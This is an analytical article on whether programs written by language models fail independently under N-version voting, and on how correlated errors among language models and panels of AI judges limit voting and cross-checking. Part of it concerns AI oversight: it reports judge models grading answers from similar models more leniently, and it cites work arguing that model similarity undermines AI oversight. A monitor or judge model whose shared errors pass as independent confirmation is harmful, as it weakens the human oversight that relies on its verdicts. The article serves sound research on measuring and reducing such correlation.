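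Better testing might have achieved more than voting did. A program with the circle fault has only an 8% chance of failing an acceptance test of 200 cases, but a 98% chance of failing one of 10,000. Back-to-back testing needs no reference program, and on the same 10,000 cases it would show about four disagreements if some but not all versions had the fault.

### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

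*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used many small problems instead of one specification. The 224 problems came from programming contests, leaving out those that models almost always or almost never solved. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, with five attempts for each combination of model, language and prompting style. The three styles asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning before the solution, or an unconventional solution. That comes to 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 in total.

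Each program first had to pass three basic tests, and 40.8% did not. Another 40.2% passed every test, and the remaining 19.0% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge-case tests, which covered boundary values, very large inputs and unusual structures.

To find out how much voting helped, the researchers counted a group of programs as correct on a problem only if the majority was right on every test. They then compared the group's reliability with what it would have been if its members had failed independently. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is

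(reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of the members).

Redundancy effectiveness is 1 if voting achieves the whole gain possible under independence, and 0 if it achieves none. For example, if single programs are correct 88% of the time and voting raises this to 91%, compared with the 95% expected from independent failures, redundancy effectiveness is 3/7, or 0.43.

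The researchers calculate reliability under independence from each program's overall failure rate on the tests. Suppose three programs each fail one test out of ten. If they failed independently, the majority would be right on a given test with probability 0.972, and on all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. If all three actually fail on the same test, voting gains nothing. If they fail on three different tests, the majority is right every time, which is better than independence predicts. The published values sum the gains over many groups before dividing, because the ratio is unstable for a group with little room to improve.

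| Versions in a group share or mix | Effectiveness with three versions | Effectiveness with five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same prompting style | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different prompting styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting achieved less than half of the possible gain, and using five versions instead of three did not noticeably change that share. Varying the model made the largest difference, and varying the prompt made the smallest. Asking a model to be unconventional had little effect on which tests its programs failed.

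The choice of models also matters. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures, and groups of versions from these two models reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. With two weak models, Ministral-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, five-version voting was worse than using an average version alone.

These results conflict with an assumption some developers still make. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making language models more reliable by running them several times and voting. It assumes that errors are statistically independent across runs of one model with different random seeds, and that failed runs do not systematically converge on the same wrong answer. On the contest problems, groups of programs from one model achieved only about a quarter of the gain that independence would have allowed.

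### Why one model's programs can look more reliable

Groups from a single model nevertheless had higher absolute reliability, 0.92 with three versions and 0.94 with five, compared with 0.90 and 0.91 for groups from different models. This advantage is largely due to the basic tests each program had to pass first.

Suppose 80 programs from a strong model and 20 from a weak model pass those tests. There are 82,160 possible groups of three from the strong model's programs and 1,140 from the weak model's. The strong model therefore supplies 99% of the single-model groups, although it wrote 80% of the surviving programs. Its groups start with high reliability and gain little from voting, because its programs tend to fail the same tests.

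A developer might reasonably care more about absolute reliability than about the share of a theoretical gain that a combination of models achieves. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. No combination beat the best single model, which supports the earlier argument for one good version over several ordinary ones. Nogueira and colleagues recommend measuring the strongest model alone before combining it with others.

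The absolute values warrant some caution. The paper gives the average reliability of a single program as 0.88, but its other figures imply that only about 68% of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the other tests. It does not explain the difference. Perhaps the reliability figures exclude the edge cases.

### Edge cases and shared causes

Nogueira and colleagues measured correlation directly by counting the tests that both programs in a pair failed, subtracting the number expected by chance and dividing by the standard deviation. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, 0.9 shared failures are expected by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If both fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. The paper concludes that failures are more strongly correlated on edge cases, where the average score was 3.39, compared with 2.04 on ordinary tests. The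 share of pairs with a statistically significant positive score was also higher on edge cases, at 72% compared with 66%.

The increase is probably much smaller than these scores suggest. For any pair, the score equals the correlation φ multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it rises with T even if φ stays the same. With 10 ordinary tests and 20.6 edge-case tests, the average scores correspond to a φ of roughly 0.68 and 0.77. If three of the ten ordinary tests were the basic ones and the researchers left them out of the score, the difference could disappear. Either way, the correlation is high on both kinds of test.

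The researchers also inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. In one problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow and failed on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none. Another problem was to determine how values on a grid were connected. There, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, instead of the actual layout.

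Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity, which seems too strong if the purpose is voting. Programs built on the same misconception can still outvote each other's failures if those failures fall on different inputs, as they mostly did with the cosine fault of 1986. But a shared cause makes it riskier to assume that the failures will also fall on different inputs outside the test.

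Differences in code are also a poor guide to whether programs fail independently. On a scale where 1 means identical, C++ programs by different models had an average similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for programs by the same model. Programs by different models still failed together far more often than they would by chance.

It is hard to predict which tasks several models will all fail. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found only a weak association between such failures and the complexity of the solution. Some failures came from mishandled edge cases, and others from vague instructions combined with strict tests, for example when a model chose reasonable column names for a file but the test expected different ones. Part of the correlation between models' failures on coding benchmarks may therefore come from the tests.

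### Pairing human and AI programs

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs written by 14 language models with thousands that people had submitted to a contest website before such models were common. The programs solved three small mathematical tasks and were studied in pairs, where a pair fails only if both programs fail. Pairs of AI programs generally failed more often than they would if the two programs failed independently, and so did pairs of human programs. Pairs with one program of each kind usually did best, and a few failed less often than they would under independence.

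However, many of the reported improvements are misleadingly large. The researchers imitated better development by removing the least reliable programs until almost every program left was perfect. Suppose that N perfect programs remain, along with one that fails with probability q. A random program then fails with probability q/(N + 1). If a pair may contain the same program twice, it fails with probability q/(N + 1)², so pairing reduces failures by a factor of N + 1, however diverse the programs are. The published numbers for one of the tasks fit this almost exactly:

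| Programs | Perfect programs | Reported improvement from pairing |
|---|---|---|
| All human | 2,091 | 2,093 times |
| All AI | 1,205 | 1,206 times |
| Human, in C | 896 | 897 times |
| AI, in C | 383 | 384 times |

The larger human values seem to show only that there were more perfect human programs, although the paper interprets them as superior diversity. Almeida and colleagues do warn that a single remaining fault can inflate the ratios. They also call one 2.9-million-fold improvement deceptive because the human program in the pair was already reliable by itself. Their finding that different programming languages greatly help AI programs depends partly on similarly extreme ratios, so it does not outweigh the modest effect on the 224 contest problems.

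The data on individual tests are more informative, and they clearly show that the two groups of programs had difficulty with different inputs. On one task, human programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, while programs by commercial models failed about 2.5% of the time on the same tests. On another task, the AI programs failed nearly everywhere, possibly because of the output format, and the human programs mostly succeeded. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts a benefit from mixing methods when the methods have difficulty with different inputs. But much of the difference arose because one group was better at a given task, and a developer who knew which group was better could use it alone.

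Such comparisons may become harder as people write more of their code with AI assistance. *SPECA* (2026) describes an audit of separately built programs for running the Ethereum network, in which 76.5% of the valid findings came from checking whether a bug in one program also occurred in others. The paper suggests that teams using similar AI assistants may introduce similar bugs, but it does not measure this.

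### How far the results reach

Both the launch interceptor experiment and the contest study reject independence, but neither gives a correlation that an engineer could apply to another project. Ron and colleagues used one small specification and requested a single program from each combination of harness, model and language. Another run could produce a different worst version or a different number of circle faults, which would change the average improvement from voting. The specification has been in print since 1986, so the models may have been trained on it or on solutions to it.

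The contest study covers far more problems, but it left out the largest models, and many of those it tested were small or already old in July 2026. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are a best case for independence because their instructions are clear and each has one correct behaviour. This removes ambiguity as a cause of shared failures. However, contest solutions are widely available online, and models that learned from the same solutions may make the same mistakes. The researchers think memorisation is unlikely to explain the correlation, since the strongest models had the least correlated failures.

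Stronger models may soon make these tests uninformative. None of Codex's 11 accepted versions failed on any of the million inputs, so the experiment cannot show whether their remaining faults, if any, would coincide. Testing this would require a harder specification or many more inputs. Voting rules also need further study. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) found that choosing the most common solution can amplify shared mistakes, while a selection method based on diversity achieved up to 95% of the theoretical maximum performance.

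Martyn Thomas, commenting on a different paper about AI-written versions, suggested that several language models might share weaknesses, just as similarly taught programmers do. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (2026), a message to a system safety mailing list, he hoped for further research before anyone claims that the technique is adequate for safety applications. The circle fault supports his caution, because it appeared in programs from several harnesses and in all three languages.

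## Which differences between language models make their errors differ

Someone who wants one language model to check another has to choose how the two should differ. The second model could come from another company, have a different size or architecture (the arrangement of the network's internal parts), learn from other data, or have different post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The easiest option is to run the same model again with a new prompt or a higher sampling temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. On the contest problems that Nogueira and colleagues used, changing the model helped more than changing the prompt, but two models can differ in any of the ways above.

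### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, mostly using answers from two public leaderboards. (Kim, Vouk and McAllister, who compared voting rules, are a different group.) Stanford's HELM leaderboard had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. A leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

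For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers matched. On HELM, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with a third for models choosing at random among a question's three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. All the pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM matched more often than they would have by choosing at random.

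These rates leave out how often both models are wrong. An appendix to the same paper has a more useful measure for someone relying on a pair of models. It is the share of questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer, out of those that at least one got wrong. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, this share was about 24% on both leaderboards. On those questions, comparing the two models' answers would have revealed no disagreement.

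Multiple-choice questions offer only a few ways to be wrong. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots from five companies on 500 everyday calculations with no answer options. Several of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose software supplied the correct answers. The chatbots were wrong on 37% to 55% of the tasks, and the correlations between their errors were about 0.40 to 0.65. If two chatbots were each wrong 45% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, one would be wrong nearly three quarters of the time when the other was.

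However, the chatbots often made different mistakes. One task was to calculate what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. Two chatbots gave the correct answer, $53,892.27, while the others gave $53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45. Comparing any two of these wrong answers would have shown that at least one was wrong. The last answer was less than two dollars off, and the strict scoring rule counted many such near misses as errors.

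### Provider, architecture and size

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how each feature of a pair changes the rate at which its wrong answers match, with the other features held fixed:

| Feature of the pair | Change on HELM | Change on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2 points | +7 points |
| Same architecture | No data | +8 points |
| Sizes further apart by one standard deviation | No data | −2 points |
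| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 points | +5 points |

Choosing a model from another company reduces agreement only slightly. On HELM, the agreement rate for two models of average accuracy falls from 62% to 60%. On Hugging Face, changing both the company and the architecture reduces it from 54% to 40%, which is still three times the rate for random choices.

Even the effect of architecture may arise because some models with the same architecture started from the same trained network, since many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of others. Size by itself made almost no difference once the regression accounted for accuracy, though models of similar size matched somewhat more often.

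Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

The researchers also asked 20 models from five companies to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Whether two models came from the same company had no statistically clear effect on how strongly their errors correlated. The researchers then simulated 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants according to its model. If the firms had ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When the firms used different models, about 20% got none, though some of these were presumably poor candidates whom every firm was right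 to reject. The share was only slightly higher when the firms used various models from a single company, but much higher when they all used the same model. Most of the benefit therefore came from using more than one model rather than more than one company.

### A similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of error similarity that uses every question, including those that only one model gets wrong. Raw agreement is a poor measure because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. Error consistency, an earlier measure, corrects for this and equals the error correlation φ when the two models are equally accurate. But it counts two different wrong answers as agreement and doesn't account for each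 model's confidence.

The new measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the probability that each model gives to each option. The observed agreement is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If they were independent and each question had n options, their expected agreement would be

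expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1).

The division by n − 1 assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. The measure is then

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

It is 0 for models that agree as often as independent models would, and it approaches 1 for models that confidently give the same answers. Goel and colleagues illustrate it with two models and two questions, each with options A and B:

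| Question | Correct option | Model 1 gives A and B | Model 2 gives A and B | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 |
| Second | B | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 |

The observed agreement is the average of 0.66 and 0.56, or 0.61. Model 1 gives the correct option an average probability of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and model 2 gives it (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55. The expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505)/0.495 = 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second.

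CAPA depends heavily on how confident the models are. Suppose two models always prefer the same answer to two-option questions and are right half the time. If both give their preferred answer a probability of 0.6, CAPA is 0.04. If both give it 0.9, CAPA is 0.64, although their preferred answers have not changed. CAPA can therefore rise because models have become more confident, even if they don't share more mistakes.

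### Architecture, post-training and prompts

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare architectures more directly. Most language models are transformers, and Mamba is an alternative design. The Falcon3 family includes a model of each kind with 7 billion parameters. The researchers compared both with transformers of similar size from two other families, Llama and Mistral. They did this for the "base" models and again for the versions with instruction tuning, a form of post-training:

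| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

They concluded that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. But in the table, replacing the Falcon transformer with Falcon Mamba reduced similarity to Llama and Mistral by more than half in every case, so changing the architecture may still help make errors differ. This evidence comes from only one model family, though. The researchers also chose Llama and Mistral models about as accurate as Falcon Mamba but mention no such match for the Falcon transformer, so accuracy may explain part of the difference.

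Instruction tuning made every pair of models more similar, and it multiplied CAPA by between four and seven for pairs from different families. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models on similar sets of instructions. The increase may also come from overconfidence, which Goel and colleagues found in the tuned models but not in the base models. Overconfidence would raise CAPA even if tuning left the models' preferred answers unchanged.

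The evidence on training data is indirect, because none of these comparisons varied the data alone. Although their architectures differ, the two Falcon base models resembled each other more than either resembled Llama or Mistral. Shared training data would explain this, but so would other choices the developer made for both models.

Changing the prompt appears to do little to make a model's errors differ. Kim and colleagues rated résumés with a short prompt and a longer one with detailed criteria, and the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. They also cite a 2024 study by Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, in which changing the prompt or the temperature did not make up for the lack of variety in a single model's output. That study concerned variety rather than errors, but there is reason to expect the same of errors. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.95, a majority of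 three random draws will choose it 99% of the time. Resampling helps only when the model already gives the right answer a good chance.

### Do more accurate models share more errors?

In the regression by Kim and colleagues, accuracy mattered more than company on HELM. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group, leaving out models by the same developer. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, including in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and in most tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

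A version of CAPA that does not use probabilities showed the same trend, so growing confidence cannot fully explain it. One alternative measure, which compares the models' full probability distributions without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

More accurate models could score as more similar without having become more alike. They err mainly on hard questions, and a hard question may have one tempting wrong option. Suppose that 20% of the questions on a four-option test are traps, on which every model that errs picks the same wrong option. On the other questions, a model that errs picks a wrong option at random. On any given question, the models err independently of one another.

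| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Each is wrong on traps | 50% | 50% |
| Each is wrong on other questions | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong answers match when both are wrong | 47% | 91% |
| CAPA, ignoring confidence | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Same wrong answer, as a share of all questions | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The strong models look much more alike than the weak models by both measures, although the two groups behave exactly the same on traps and differ only in that the strong models no longer fail elsewhere. The strong models also give matching wrong answers less than half as often as the weak ones.

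Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same error. Suppose that 2% of the answers in the key to a four-option test are wrong and that models otherwise err independently and at random. If two models are each really wrong half the time, their answers match on 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong, barely more than the third expected by chance. If each is really wrong 5% of the time, the share rises to 87%, because most of the matching answers marked wrong are actually correct.

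To test whether difficulty explained their trend, Goel and colleagues sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was nearly constant across levels of difficulty and slightly higher for the hardest questions. This is evidence against difficulty as the main explanation, but it is inconclusive. A question that few models answer correctly may have one tempting wrong option or several, and a question with a wrong answer key will also be classed as hard. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in difficulty or distinguish near-correct answers from other errors.

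The trend also depends on the measure. One measure is the share of Hugging Face questions on which two models gave the same wrong answer, out of those that at least one of them got wrong. According to the regression, this share is about the same for two models well above average in accuracy as for two well below average. Chance alone would make the share fall as models improve, so a constant share still suggests that their errors become more dependent. But it also means that comparing answers would miss about the same fraction of errors whether the models are strong or weak, and strong models make fewer errors.

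Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where the strongest models had the least correlated failures. Both findings could be true, because Nogueira and colleagues measured correlation across the tests for one programming problem, while the leaderboard studies compared models across many questions. Suppose two strong models solve nine problems out of ten and both fail the tenth, one because its program is too slow on large inputs and the other because its program mishandles an empty list. They fail the same problem but different tests. Programming problems also don't offer a list of tempting wrong answers. Calculating both kinds of correlation for the same models and problems would show whether the difference in measurement explains the conflict.

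### Predicting shared errors from ordinary writing

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models fail together by measuring how differently they write in response to open-ended prompts, which have no right answers. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 prompts from each of 38 models.

Their method relies on file compression, which shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. Let C(x) and C(y) be the compressed lengths of two texts and C(xy) the compressed length of both joined together. The distance between them is

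(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 750 bytes together, the distance is (750 − 400)/500 = 0.7. If they shared no patterns, they would compress to 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

This distance also reflects how often each model uses particular characters. To remove that effect, the researchers randomly shuffled the bytes of every response 20 times and measured the distances again. Shuffling keeps the count of each byte but destroys the order. They then used regression to predict each pair's real distance from its shuffled distance, and kept the part the shuffled distance did not explain. Two models are far apart on this final measure if they arrange their text more differently than their use of characters alone would suggest.

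Next, the models answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair, Tieman and Markou calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer, out of all comparisons in which at least one was wrong. To account for tempting wrong options, they checked how often the other 36 models' wrong answers coincided.

For example, suppose that two models are each wrong 40% of the time. If they err independently, at least one is wrong 64% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so both are wrong in a quarter of the cases where at least one is. If the other models' wrong answers coincide half the time, we would expect these two to share a wrong answer in half of that quarter, or 12.5% of those cases. If they actually share one in 25% of those cases, the excess as a share of the largest possible excess is (0.25 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125) = 0.14.

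The actual excess was typically about this large, so tempting options do not explain all of the agreement. However, the calculation uses each model's overall error rate, so the excess still includes the effect of the same questions being hard for both models.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer errors. After adjusting for accuracy and differences in meaning, the partial rank correlation between difference in writing and excess agreement was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Differences in meaning alone did not clearly predict shared errors after adjusting for accuracy.

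Distance accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranking that remains after the adjustments (−0.216 squared). Even the pairs that wrote most differently shared more errors than expected, with an excess agreement of 0.086, compared with 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike.

The result also depends on how the researchers adjusted the data. Before they removed the effect of character use, greater distance went with slightly more shared errors. Without the adjustment for meaning, the correlation ranged from −0.026 to −0.143 depending on how they adjusted for accuracy, though they give reasons for preferring the method that produced −0.143. The measures of writing and meaning overlap a great deal, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

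Even so, a developer could use this method to screen models without seeing their internal workings or having questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou did not test whether it predicts shared errors better than company names do, and they left to future work whether choosing models that write differently improves a group's performance. Training a model to make different errors would be more direct, but Goel and colleagues called it "a challenging open problem" to make a model less similar to others without harming its capabilities.

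### Choosing between accuracy and difference

A language model grades another model's answers more leniently when the two make similar errors. Goel and colleagues found this when they had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers, and the effect remained after they adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The preference extended beyond the judge's own model family, so using a judge from another company does not necessarily remove it.

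Kim and colleagues graded other models' multiple-choice answers using a judge model's own answers as the key. The judge then accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, and rejected the right answer to any question it had got wrong. Judges therefore overestimated models less accurate than themselves and underestimated more accurate ones.

But a more accurate model can be a better choice than a more different one. In the hiring simulation, firms found the best applicants when they used the latest model from each company. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

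The same trade-off arises when a second model checks the first. Suppose the first model is wrong 10% of the time. If the second is also wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong on 5.5% of questions. If the second is instead wrong 30% of the time, with a correlation of only 0.2, both will be wrong on 5.7%. The weaker model is no better as a check despite the much lower correlation, so a developer should compare how often each pair fails together on questions like those it will face in use. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to calibrate the error estimates for each combination of model and judge.

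## A panel of nine AI judges worth about two votes

Adding a model to a panel helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the others. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much nine language models add to one another when they judge text in place of human annotators. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B.

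In the main task, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. If the first is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the second is "A musician is entertaining a crowd", some people would say the second follows, and others that it only might be true. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. AlphaNLI has a different task, which is to choose which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and a judge's answer counted as wrong if it differed from their most common label.

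### The effective number of votes

Suppose that k judges are equally accurate. Score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let v be the variance of one judge's scores over the items. If the judges erred independently, the variance of their average score would be v/k. If each pair has an error correlation of φ, each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of φv, and the variance of the average becomes

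(kv + k(k − 1)φv) / k² = v(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

A panel of n independent judges would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation (φ) among Kohli's 36 pairs of judges on MNLI was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding any number of similar judges would gain less than half a vote. On average, five of the nine judges were together worth 1.96 votes.

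Kohli repeated the measurement on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses to a prompt:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if the judges voted independently | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

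The panel was slightly better than its best member on MNLI and worse on the other three datasets. It beat its average member, though, which was right 67.5% of the time on MNLI. By calculation, two independent judges of that accuracy would also be right 67.5% of the time if they broke ties at random, and three would be right about 79% of the time. The panel's 72.0% falls between the two, as expected for 2.18 votes.

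The last row of the table comes from a simulation. Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty and recorded how often each judge gave each answer at each level. The simulation then drew each of the nine votes independently from those frequencies. The real panel fell 22 points short of the simulated one on MNLI, and Kohli attributes only 6.8% of this shortfall to shared difficulty. However, the difficulty levels reflect how much people disagreed, which may be a poor guide to which items are hard for language models. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, enough variation in difficulty could produce the whole shortfall even if the judges had nothing else in common.

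The effective number of votes does not measure how accurate a panel is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. A panel of five small open models was worth 2.77 votes, and its majority was right 70.5% of the time. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56 and was worth only 1.41 votes, but its majority was right 93.3% of the time. In a constructed test where a biased subgroup of judges failed together, majority verdicts became less reliable, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

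If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs and their average correlation is 0.206, treating the votes as 1,000 independent observations understates the variance by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues simulated, counting every vote separately made one set of responses look significantly better than the other, while counting each pair once did not.

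### What a unanimous verdict is worth

All nine of Kohli's judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had erred independently, each 32.5% of the time, they would all have been right on about 29 items and all wrong on less than one. On 29 of the 51 items, the judges gave the same wrong label, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels. The panel therefore reached 319 unanimous verdicts, of which 90.9% were right. In Kohli's simulation of independent voting, about 99.98% of unanimous verdicts were right.

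Agreement between a much smaller number of independent judges would be equally good evidence. Suppose that the three labels are equally common, that each judge is right 67.5% of the time, and that wrong answers are divided evenly between the other two labels. If two independent judges agree, the probability that they are right is

0.675² / (0.675² + 2 × 0.1625²) = 0.90.

For three independent judges it is 0.97. A unanimous verdict from the nine models was therefore worth about as much as agreement between two independent judges of the same average accuracy.

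### Are these really errors?

People also disagreed on many of the 51 items. Thirty-six came from the most contested third of the sample, and on 22, fewer than half the human annotators chose the most common label. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be defensible readings, and the 9.1% error rate among unanimous verdicts is not a good estimate of how often nine models would agree on a plain falsehood.

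Ambiguity in the items does not explain the low number of effective votes. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, more than on the full sample but still far from nine. On RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, the panel was worth slightly less than on MNLI.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, answer part of the objection that the sampling favoured contested items. Like Kohli, they sampled 1,000 items from each dataset, split about equally among low, medium and high disagreement. When they used nearly all the available items instead, their two main measures of panel size changed by no more than 5.6%. But all these items come from a single collection, ChaosNLI, whose creators gathered many labels per item to study disagreement.

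Several of Kohli's judges were also old by 2026. Li and colleagues used 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. By Kohli's formula, all 32 together were worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Their average accuracy on MNLI was 66.0%, slightly below that of the older panel. Since the newer models are far more capable in most other respects, some of the measured error probably reflects a difference in convention between the models and the people who labelled the items.

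Li and colleagues also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, to avoid treating the most common label as the only correct one. The 32 judges estimated the human shares about as well as two to four randomly drawn human labels per item would have. So the panel also gives little information about the range of human opinion.

Kohli found that people were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes depending on the dataset. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool of 100, rather than following the same people across the whole sample. The draws for a given item are independent by construction, so the calculation cannot detect groups of people who share a bias across items. The same annotators also determined which answers counted as correct. The comparison therefore probably favors people, but the difference is large enough that nine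 people would plausibly be more independent than nine models.

Comparing a panel with its best member requires trusted labels for some items, because nobody knows which judge is best without them. Results from one task may not identify the best judge for another. Grok 4.6 was the least accurate of the 32 judges on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI. A panel is a reasonable precaution for someone who cannot test the judges, but calculating its effective number of votes also requires trusted labels. Kohli's estimate became stable at about 200 to 300 items, which would be enough to measure each judge's accuracy with a standard error of about three percentage points.

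### Sampling one model or asking several

The simplest voting method, self-consistency, uses only one model. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common final answer wins. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 answers raised the accuracy of an early Google model, PaLM-540B, on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

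Self-consistency removes errors that the model makes on only some attempts, but it reinforces a wrong answer if that is the one the model gives most often. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting reduced the accuracy of small models on most problems in a hard science benchmark.

Longer reasoning can strengthen such favourites. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. This made agreement between samples weaker evidence that an answer was right, although reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could make a difference. Kohli saw a similar effect across models. When the nine judges reasoned step by step, their effective number fell from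 2.18 to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

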